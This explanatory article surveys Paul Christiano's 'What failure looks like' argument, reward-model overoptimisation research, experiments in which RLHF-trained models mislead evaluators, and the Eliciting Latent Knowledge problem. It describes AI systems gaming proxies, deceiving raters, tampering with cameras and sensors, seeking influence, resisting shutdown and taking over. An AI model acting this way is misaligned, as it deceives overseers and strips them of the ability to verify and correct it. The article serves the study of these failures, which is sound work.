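# Paul Christiano's "You Get What You Measure" Argument About Training AI on Human Oversight

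## The argument of "What failure looks like"

"You get what you measure" is an argument about how artificial intelligence could go badly wrong without any single dramatic accident. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made it in a March 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*. He claims that machine learning makes goals whose success people can check quickly, such as increasing sales or winning votes, much easier to pursue than others. Much of what people care about can't be checked quickly, so they pursue a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. Proxies tend to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises them hard, which is known as Goodhart's law. Christiano worries that AI will optimise proxies so much harder than any institution has so far that human intentions will end up having little effect on where society goes.

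Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) there. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He has sat on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI since September 2026, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's own board (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*).

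RLHF is a clear example of training on a measurement. A language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It scores each answer, and a wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction that people would choose the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the language model, over many attempts, so that its answers score higher. The language model is therefore trained on a prediction of human approval, and whether an answer is true or useful affects that prediction only as far as the raters could tell.

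The 2019 argument covers any process that tries many things and keeps what scores well, not just RLHF. Christiano contrasted it with the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He thought failure would probably not look like that, at least if progress was slow enough for AI to spread through the economy first. If progress was very fast, he expected something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory. The whole story applies only if people have failed at intent alignment, Christiano's term for building AI that is trying to do what its operators want.

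### Part I in five steps

1. Trial and error works for goals that someone can check quickly. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever would produce the vote. Now suppose the aim is to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, which depends on whether her winning would help to bring about the kind of society he wants. No quick test tells good help from bad, so trial and error has nothing to select on. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Data still matter, but the helper must also understand what to learn from them. Christiano gives other pairs of the same kind: raising someone's reported life satisfaction against helping them live a good life, or increasing wealth on paper against increasing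 real control over resources.

2. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. Institutions already do better at what they can measure, and machine learning lets them try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions. When a commenter asked why AI should make this old problem worse, Christiano answered that "machine learning" largely refers to techniques that try a lot of things and do more of what works, or that consider a lot of things and do the one that they predict will work. He granted that this was not a necessary feature of AI. Nor was he forecasting fiercer competition. In the comments under Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), a critique by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he explained that people and firms with measurable goals already tend to win out and to control a growing share of resources. What he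 expected to change was how much easier those goals are to pursue.

3. The proxies that people build come apart from their aims. A police force exists to prevent crime, but what it can track is reported crime, complaints, and how safe people say they feel. At first the obvious way to improve those figures is to prevent crime. Under enough optimisation other ways take over: the system hides failures of law enforcement, suppresses complaints, fosters a false sense of security, and in the end coerces and manipulates citizens. The figures improve throughout. Christiano expects companies that optimise for profit to drift in the same way towards manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who try to spend their profits on changing the world find themselves among advisers who merely convince them that they have changed it. That last case is perhaps the most troubling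 of his examples, since money is one of the things that would normally let a dissatisfied person act on their own judgment.

4. Patching works for a while. People notice the suppressed complaints, choose a better measure and forbid the worst tactics, and Christiano expects such repairs to succeed for some time. As the whole system grows more complex, though, designing the repairs becomes too hard for human reasoning. People then hand that job to trial and error as well, which needs a measurable target of its own, perhaps one that looks further ahead. An automated police auditor, for example, would owe its position to audits that satisfied the people who commissioned them. Eventually any large repair also has to overcome the combined pull of millions of systems that are each optimising for something simple. Christiano asserts this step more than he shows it, and a great deal hangs on it, because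 if people could go on improving their measures, the divergence of proxies would be a recurring nuisance and not a catastrophe. Critics have concentrated on it for that reason.

5. Human reasoning loses its hold on the course of society. At present, people who think and talk about the future they want are a powerful influence on what happens. That influence shrinks as reasoning honed by trial and error gets stronger. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public has a vague sense that they have, but the resulting movements for reform are badly aimed. A state that really slows down falls behind economically and militarily, and appearing prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals. Educated opinion is honestly divided, since people are in fact getting richer for a while, and the shift in control looks a lot like familiar corporate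 lobbying. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

### Part II

In the second half of the post, the danger comes from AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training searches through a vast number of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeps those that perform well. A policy that sought influence above all would perform well, because systems that perform well are trusted with more. Rewarding systems that seem nice only gives such a policy a reason to seem nice. Christiano did not know how often training would produce these policies, but found it very plausible that it would do so by default. They would behave usefully until the world could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Then they would stop cooperating, which the post calls "going out with a bang". Christiano later said that in Part I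 people get what they measure in training, while in Part II they do not get even that. He also warned that there was no clear line between the two. An automated police system that begins seizing resources to avoid being switched off might be following a broken proxy, or might have stopped pursuing the proxy altogether.

### What Christiano said he meant

The post is short and abstract, and Christiano later corrected some readings of it. Ngo had read Part I as a story about narrow tools without goals of their own. Christiano replied that he had not meant to limit it to such tools, and that the systems in both parts have a detailed understanding of the world and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals. Ngo thought this undermined the argument, because a system that understands what it is doing does not need trial and error, so he saw no reason why it should be limited to goals that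 suit trial and error. Christiano answered that it is the humans who work by trial and error. They do not understand what goes on inside the systems, so they choose among them by results. They can find a system that achieves a goal this way if they can check the results, but Christiano saw no plausible way to choose one for other goals.

Ngo's second point seems to me more serious for the argument. Many real tasks take years to show results, so developers will mostly train systems on short tasks and rely on the skills carrying over to long ones. Ngo asked why a system trained this way would favour measurable goals on long tasks. Christiano called this the key point and admitted that his post had glossed over it. He thought that a system able to extend its plans from 100 days to 10,000 would often pursue a long-term goal similar to its short-term one, and that if the short-term goal was a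 measurable proxy, the long-term goal would be one too. He accepted that systems might instead carry over the goal that people intended, which would be one way of solving alignment. But he argued that success in going from short horizons to long ones did not imply success in going from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones.

Ngo and Christiano's disagreement applies to RLHF, in which developers give a large language model instructions and reward it when a person thinks it has succeeded. The model might learn to follow instructions, or it might learn to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly. Ratings cannot distinguish the two when the person cannot tell whether the model succeeded or only appeared to. Ngo found the first outcome more natural because a model would be poor at fooling anyone for most of training. Christiano thought models were already responding to quirks of the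 people and procedures that graded them. Neither had data that could settle the matter in 2021, and Christiano called it a wide open empirical question how far such learning would generalize.

He was also more careful in the comments than in the post about what humanity stands to lose, which is relative influence. Humans are now almost the only thing steering the future, and AI will introduce other reasoning that can steer it. People could benefit enormously from AI and still have a shrinking say in what happens, if automated systems gain from the same advances. Ngo pointed out that someone could have given a similar warning centuries ago about machines becoming stronger than people. Christiano replied that physical power serves all long-term goals about equally well, whereas automated reasoning may better serve goals that resemble what developers trained it on. He also did not count every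 harmful side effect as steering, and said Facebook's newsfeed pushes the world towards political polarisation only in the sense that a toaster pushes it towards more toast. Something like A/B testing, in which a company tries variants on its users and keeps the winner, comes much closer to steering in his view, because scaling it up to more users and longer periods would move the world towards whatever the company selected for.

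When Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, listed dangers that the post left out, Christiano answered that he was only trying to describe what happens if intent alignment fails. He was not predicting that AI would probably end in disaster, and his median expectation in 2019 was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the 2021 exchange he discussed the chance that people could train a system to be something like genuinely helpful if they really tried. He said he argued with pessimists that the chance was at least 25% or 50%, and with optimists that it was at most 50% or 75%. He has become more worried since, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he wrote of a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

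### How such a world ends

The longest correction came from a 2019 exchange with Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the risks of advanced AI. A Vox article had read Part I as ending in human irrelevance but not necessarily extinction. Shulman blamed this reading on Christiano's phrasing, which he thought had misled readers into imagining a world without robot armies. He argued that in both parts of the story, badly aligned AI ends up controlling or creating the military power that matters, and humanity cannot then regain what it has lost, even if it unites.

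Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state, and said that by "influence" he had always meant to include control of the military. But he did not think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people quite simply, for example by training them to take actions that they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. Those videos would still look fine once things had gone badly wrong, and recognising the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for humans. Shulman objected that Christiano himself had described how such a system might tamper with the camera, which later became a research problem in its own right. Christiano replied that he had been describing a problem there, not the most likely outcome. He argued that most routes to tampering pass through stages that leave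 hints, and that a weaker AI could spot those hints and give the behaviour a lower rating. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

They were closer to agreement on timing. Christiano accepted that an outright AI takeover would follow soon after the slow decline, perhaps within about a year, because he expected technological change to be extremely fast by then. He conceded that Part I was misleading about this, especially its last sentence, which describes humanity spreading through the stars with its values as one minor force among many. He thought an onlooker might barely notice the period Part I describes, but he had dwelt on it because it was the last time anyone could still do something. Shulman doubted that the world would stay in such a middle state. He expected people with fairly well aligned AI to use it to build better aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation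 by click-maximising websites, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. The one lasting mixture he could imagine was a patchwork of states, in which AI had taken over, say, the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control.

Christiano later moved closer to Shulman's view. Asked whether "you get what you measure" was a separate threat from AI that seeks power, he said he regarded its catastrophic versions as a subset of that threat, or a way of framing it, and that the problem would become permanent mainly through power-seeking by misaligned systems. Even without such power-seeking, reliance on measurable goals might keep people from using AI well on problems without quick feedback, such as improving governance. He considered this, like the failures of the education system, a missed opportunity but not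 in itself a threat to humanity's survival.

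## Whether the gap grows and whether people would correct it

The argument in Part I holds only if stronger optimisation pulls a proxy further from its goal and people fail to correct this in time. Researchers have tested the first claim on language models. No experiment can settle the second, so people argue about it from history and economics.

### What happens when developers optimise a reward model

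Most later work builds on an experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To test whether optimising a reward model eventually makes answers worse, they needed a true score for comparison, but collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. They instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

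The simpler of their two methods was best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a request, and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. They measured how far this moves the answers away from the starting model's usual ones with a quantity called KL divergence, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score, counted from the starting model's average, followed the curve

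R = d(a − bd)

Here a sets how fast the true score rises at first, and b sets how fast the gains erode. Both depend on the proxy. For the other method, reinforcement learning, the curve has b log d instead of bd.

With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score peaks at d = 1, which corresponds to choosing among about 6 answers. At d = 2, or about 147 answers, the entire gain is gone. Beyond that point, the chosen answers are worse than one picked at random, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a run with n up to 60,000.

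Random error in the proxy can't explain the downturn on its own. If the proxy were the true score plus well-behaved noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for noise, but the true score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

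Two of their findings are more encouraging. Larger proxies and more data gave better true scores, and a language model of 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one of 1.2 billion. The second result counts against the expectation that more capable systems will exploit a given measure more. But the researchers compared only two sizes, and they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold once models could do so.

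In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much it helps to improve the measurement. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons used to build the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The highest reachable true score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. A plain logarithm fits some of their data about as well, and in that case a million would be enough. Either way, the returns to more ratings diminish steeply.

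Fresh ratings also help, up to a point. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained the reward model as the language model changed. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

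The gold-model experiments all leave out the gap that matters most to Christiano, which is between human ratings and what people want. A gold model's scores are correct by definition, whereas human ratings are only a proxy. Gao and colleagues named this gap as the main limitation of their work, and gave the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Better reward models match the ratings more closely, but they don't bring the ratings any closer to what the raters were trying to judge.

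### Training on approval and on market success

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure that second gap with real people. They used RLHF to train models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks, then asked people whether the outputs were correct. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes each and could consult the passage. In the second, the model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes each to evaluate it and could run their own tests. RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made people judge their outputs correct more often.

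| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests as reward | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

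The experiment became a standard example of RLHF going wrong by itself, but its setup has since drawn serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code never gave the reward models the passage. It gave the language model only a short opening excerpt, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough to answer the question. They reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full text, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They didn't repeat the human study or the version with the task-specific reward model, and they examined the programming task only in part. In that task too, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

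In a response printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers defended the design, saying that truncation is common in training software and that hiding the passage imitates human judges who have no time to check long documents. That fairly describes the situation Christiano worries about, but a model that can't read the passage has no way to find the right answer, so the experiment can't show that training steered it away from a correct answer it could have found. This makes the question-answering results weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The rerun fits Christiano's claim that training works when the judge can check the result, though it changed too many things at once to prove it.

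*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace benchmark, the same training made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to Christiano's own examples, which were sales and votes. They had two open models of 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. An audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two versions of each message and picked one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions, and in one variant also on the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to look for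 deceptive or harmful content in what the trained models wrote about new products, candidates and stories.

The trained models beat their earlier versions by small margins, winning at most about 57.5% of comparisons. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The most striking increase, 188.6% for disinformation, was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the sales task, misrepresentation stayed below 3% for both models.

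Success and deception didn't always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. One version of Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but made almost no extra sales. Real people preferred a trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal to simulated shoppers carried over to them. The study supports the direction of Christiano's claim but gives little reason to think the effect is large at this level of optimisation. It also studied a harm that another model could count, so a developer could penalise it. The harder cases for Christiano are those where nobody has a count of the harm.

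### Would people notice?

The pseudonymous forum writer grue_slinky raised the objection from history in 2019. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to common sense. In grue_slinky's view, people usually apply a new tool too widely, see where it gives absurd results, and stop using it there. grue_slinky also argued that machine learning was already in wide use by 2019, so if proxies were going to displace human aims gradually, some sign of it should have appeared.

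Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who then wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, over 90%. There is no historical precedent for that. As a sign of the problem, he pointed to concerns about bias in AI, since nobody can measure a classifier's fairness. A year later he was more doubtful about such cases and asked whether people might, on reflection, prefer a biased policing algorithm that lowered crime to biased humans who didn't. Another commenter noted that Dantzig could ignore his computer's advice, whereas a system that acts by itself may do damage before anyone looks.

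A diet of vinegar is also an easy mistake to catch. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a more recent correction, in which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. This supports grue_slinky's view, since a company noticed a fault in a widely used model and reversed it. But the flattery, like the vinegar diet, was easy to notice. Christiano's argument depends on failures that look like success to the people checking, and a record of fixing visible mistakes is little evidence about whether people would correct those.

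grue_slinky also asked why anyone should single out measurability. Deep learning needs large datasets, so one could equally predict that it will favour microeconomics over macroeconomics, where a country has only a few hundred data points on growth. Shah found the dataset example somewhat convincing, but he expected deep learning to overcome most of its other limits. He thought models would probably learn to do what people mean as well, though of all the limits this seemed to him the likeliest to remain.

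### Competition and the cost of slowing down

In a 2021 critique, Ngo starts by expecting that any new technology will do more good than harm and that people will restrict the uses that hurt them. A catastrophe on the scale Christiano describes should therefore produce unprecedented support for stopping it. Ngo then disputes four premises that Christiano's argument needs in order to overcome those expectations.

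Ngo doubted that the harms would occur. He argued that a system can't easily learn extortion from quick feedback if the arrest comes months later. Hiding police failures from every survey and study would take planning about as general as a person's, and he thought developers could train a system capable of such planning to pursue vaguer, better goals.

Ngo doubted that competition would force institutions to hand over control. He argued that voters barely look at legislation, so politicians are under little pressure to optimise it for re-election. He added that the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, and that governments already regulate finance and healthcare heavily to prevent much smaller dangers. Christiano replied that measurable goals give organisations an advantage by keeping them coherent and stable. Ngo answered that this holds only where success depends on people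 who watch the metrics. He argued that a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for growth it can sustain. Christiano responded that long-term survival and profit are measurable too, and that firms exploit how short-term figures lead up to them.

Ngo was also unconvinced that a country that slowed down would fall fatally behind. He said the United States didn't seem very worried about China, and he thought a military lead would probably depend on a few pivotal technologies that don't require remaking society. Christiano thought Ngo was wrong about American policymakers, and especially about the defence establishment.

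Lastly, Ngo saw no reason why an automated economy should be harder to understand than the present one. Much of today's economy is already opaque to the people who try to manage it, and he thought automation would let them track far more variables. He also expected millions of systems with different simple goals mostly to cancel each other out. Christiano answered that no central planner has to choose the direction, because systems with measurable goals tend to win out.

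These exchanges reflected a disagreement about what the argument has to show. Ngo wanted reasons to think that the harms of AI would outweigh the help it gives to human reasoning. Christiano considered that comparison largely irrelevant because he was concerned with people's relative influence, which can shrink even while they benefit. Ngo later added a note that he no longer fully endorsed his critique, since he had been attacking a reading Christiano did not intend. This correction most weakens Ngo's doubts about the harms, where he had assumed that AI systems would be narrow tools. His points about regulation and slack don't depend on that assumption, and Christiano answered them only briefly.

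The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in 2019. Economists study cases where one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ. They call what the agent gains at the principal's expense an agency rent. Hanson read Christiano's story as a prediction of enormous agency rents, and he saw nothing in this research to suggest that rents increase sharply as agents become smarter. In a 2020 essay, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that the research doesn't contradict Christiano, because the great losses in his story arise outside the contract between one principal and one agent. They also warned against relying on the research to support either side, because its models rarely include a principal much less capable than the agent and usually assume that someone can enforce the contract.

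### How a bad measure could become permanent

Christiano had mostly asserted that repairs would stop working. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, tried to explain why. Police chiefs or executives who give up a harmful system may do worse on the figures that decide their careers, so each waits for the others. People who profit from the system lobby against restrictions. Nobody can be sure that anything is wrong, because the available statistics are the ones the systems are improving. Shah pictured a world in which everyone alive leads a great life but has little control over the future. He described it to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared his picture, although they found the scenario convincing. If even they imagine such different outcomes, a public that sees good statistics may well fail to agree that it has a problem.

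Those three mechanisms explain why people would be slow to correct the problem. Clarke relied on two more to explain why it would become permanent. The first is that once AI does the work of doctors and lawyers, societies will close the schools that train people for those jobs and lose the ability to take the work back. The second is that the AI systems may resist changes that would lower their scores. Shah thought these two were the main reasons to expect that people would be unable to correct the problem.

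The closest precedent Clarke found was New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Trade with the British made each tribe better off, and refusing to trade was dangerous because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once established, the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war, and by 1872 they held much of the power over the country's future. Clarke also cited the slow response to climate change and the spread of farming, which arguably made life worse for thousands of years but which growing populations couldn't abandon. He called the historical evidence far from decisive and left it to future work to look for cases in which people escaped. The precedents show that such a trap is possible, but without those cases they give little indication of how likely it is.

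Clarke's most direct example of a corrupted measure was CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime. It affected officers' promotions, and officers began to under-report offences. In one year, by Clarke's account, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. People eventually caught the manipulation, but Clarke feared that it would be harder to catch in machine learning systems, which are difficult to interpret. Shah replied that researchers can inspect a neural network far more easily than a brain, so replacing individual people with AI shouldn't make institutions much more opaque. Another commenter objected that one can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, which is harder to do with Facebook's algorithm.

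Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a similar loss of control, with a different cause, in their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Losses in one area also make it harder to defend the others. For instance, a company that no longer needs employees can still lobby the government. In their account, the process could go ahead even if every AI system did what its operator asked, so it does not require the failure of intent alignment or the unmeasurable goals that Christiano's story begins with. Better measures would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

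## From bad measures to hidden knowledge

In April 2021 Christiano wrote a short story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, that returned to the question of why repairs might stop working. Its AI systems keep pursuing what developers trained them to pursue, so everything that goes wrong comes from the choice of target.

Machine learning runs factories, investment funds and military purchasing, and its designs soon become too complicated for people to assess, so people judge them by their results. The first failures are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks fine until the client tries to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything there seem well.

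People repair these faults by measuring more things over longer periods. They penalise the adviser if anyone later discovers a fraud, train on the corrected audit figures, and check on the city by satellite. Each repair works, but the AI is now trained to produce a world where nothing looks wrong next year either. So people audit the auditors and add a hundred cameras to watch the first one. By then, machines that were rewarded in training for an absence of bad reports are building the cameras and running the audits. People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of hidden dangers. Some watchdogs never find a problem, while more sceptical ones always find one but can't demonstrate it in terms a person would understand, so nobody can tell which to believe. In the end the machines seize the sensors, make them report good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

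Christiano didn't offer this story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. A commenter asked why an inspecting AI couldn't earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that every step of the plot would have to look acceptable to people even after someone had pointed out all the catches. He said this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his real view. He thought people would more likely have time to use AI to solve alignment before events became that hard to follow.

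The machines in the story can predict what every sensor will show, including the sensors they have tampered with. People would not need another camera if they could find out what the machines base those predictions on.

### The diamond and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this idea with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system runs the vault and chooses its actions as follows.

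1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and produces the footage that it expects to follow.
2. People judge samples of predicted footage, and developers train a model to imitate their judgments.
3. A planner searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted footage scores best.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and put a faked feed on the camera. The footage looks equally good in both cases, so the planner does not favor the plan that stops the thief. But the predictor can predict the faked footage only if its calculations somehow include the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

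Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People have to supply the right answers for training, so developers can train the reporter only on situations that people fully understand. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, since its attempts at tampering are obvious. They then hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI is in charge.

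The reporter might do so if it learns to be a direct translator, which puts the predictor's calculations into human terms. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space. A direct translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The reporter might instead learn to be a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would conclude from them.

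| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it after an obvious attempt to fake the feed | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

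Let T(x) be the direct translator's answer in situation x, and H(x) what a person would believe. The training label is always H(x), because a person supplies it. If developers use only situations where people are right, T(x) always equals H(x), so both reporters match every label and have the same error, however many such labels developers add. The reporters differ in the last row of the table, but the human label there is wrong, so training on it would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

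### Labels from someone who knows better

One possible solution is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the observers. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then records what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the footage is genuine. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while a direct translator gives the right one.

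The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more diligent observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. It catches every trick a human operator could devise, so it does as well in training as the direct translator. Later, a superhuman AI corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no person knows about. The diligent observer would see nothing wrong, so the reporter reports that the diamond is safe.

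Giving the operator AI assistance helps them catch more tricks but runs into a similar difficulty, since training a predictor may uncover facts about the world more easily than assisted people can understand them. The report then considers penalties on the reporter's inner workings. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so penalizing complexity should discourage it. But a direct translator becomes more complex as the predictor grows, and for a large enough predictor the human simulator is the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computing time, because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They found a way this could fail too, but couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would make the penalty work.

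"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" wins by describing one conceivable case where it fails, even an unlikely one. The counterexamples therefore show that none of the methods examined is guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The report said it wasn't obvious which reporter would result from training.

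*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) turns part of this reasoning into theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, any sufficiently capable system that scores well will imitate the evaluator, mistakes included. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. This second theorem assumes that training doesn't favor any of the capable systems that score equally well over the others. Real training does favor some, and researchers have found that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. So the theorem doesn't rule out honest reporters, but any assurance of honesty has to come from something other than the score.

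### Would honest answers carry over?

Ngo and Christiano's 2021 disagreement about generalisation also applies to the reporter. Ngo was optimistic partly because people need only a few examples to follow a loosely worded instruction in an unfamiliar field. A model that could do the same would presumably understand that a question about the diamond refers to the diamond itself.

His best argument was about the checks people make after training. Developers need so much training feedback that they can put only limited resources into each piece. Once a system is in use, people can put several orders of magnitude more resources into evaluating it, and Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying the effects of the most powerful systems for years. Training would have given the system no practice at fooling such careful checks. If it passes them anyway, Ngo thought, few motives could explain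 it, and following instructions is one of them.

Christiano expected developers to close much of that gap, because they will want systems that pass the long checks and will train towards them, perhaps on 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He also thought that a system whose skills already stretch from one second to one month has covered about six orders of magnitude, so reaching two years takes only about one more. He treated longer horizons and unmeasurable goals as separate problems because he thought a long check is the same kind of thing as a short one, whereas people can't even cleanly define what they really want. He had more hope for a series of short steps, in which each model stays helpful while becoming moderately smarter and then helps to train the next.

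The question is empirical, as Christiano said, but it is hard to test because a system that only aims at approval also looks good over long periods. Researchers therefore choose tasks whose answers they know and keep those answers out of training.

### Experiments with withheld answers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples itself and then trained it on those labels. Their method searches for the set of labels D with the highest value of

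U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

P(D) is high when the model can confidently infer each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels express a single idea. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both marked true. α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

One of their tasks was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% using its own labels, and did no better with the correct labels. So the model was better at this task than the annotators, and the researchers elicited that ability without the annotators' help.

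They also designed a task to make the method fail. They secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. The model matched their preference no more often than chance. The method finds an idea that is already prominent in the model. Whether that helps with the diamond depends on whether truth is more prominent there than human opinion, since a human simulator's answers can also be perfectly consistent.

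Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this more directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and tried a range of methods for picking the correct one. Some methods used no labels. Another trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using easy number comparisons, and then applied it to the harder problems, much as the ELK report's first proposal would. The researchers then added a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation, which presumably stands out less to the model, mostly lowered accuracy by under 5 points, and a change of tense by under 2.

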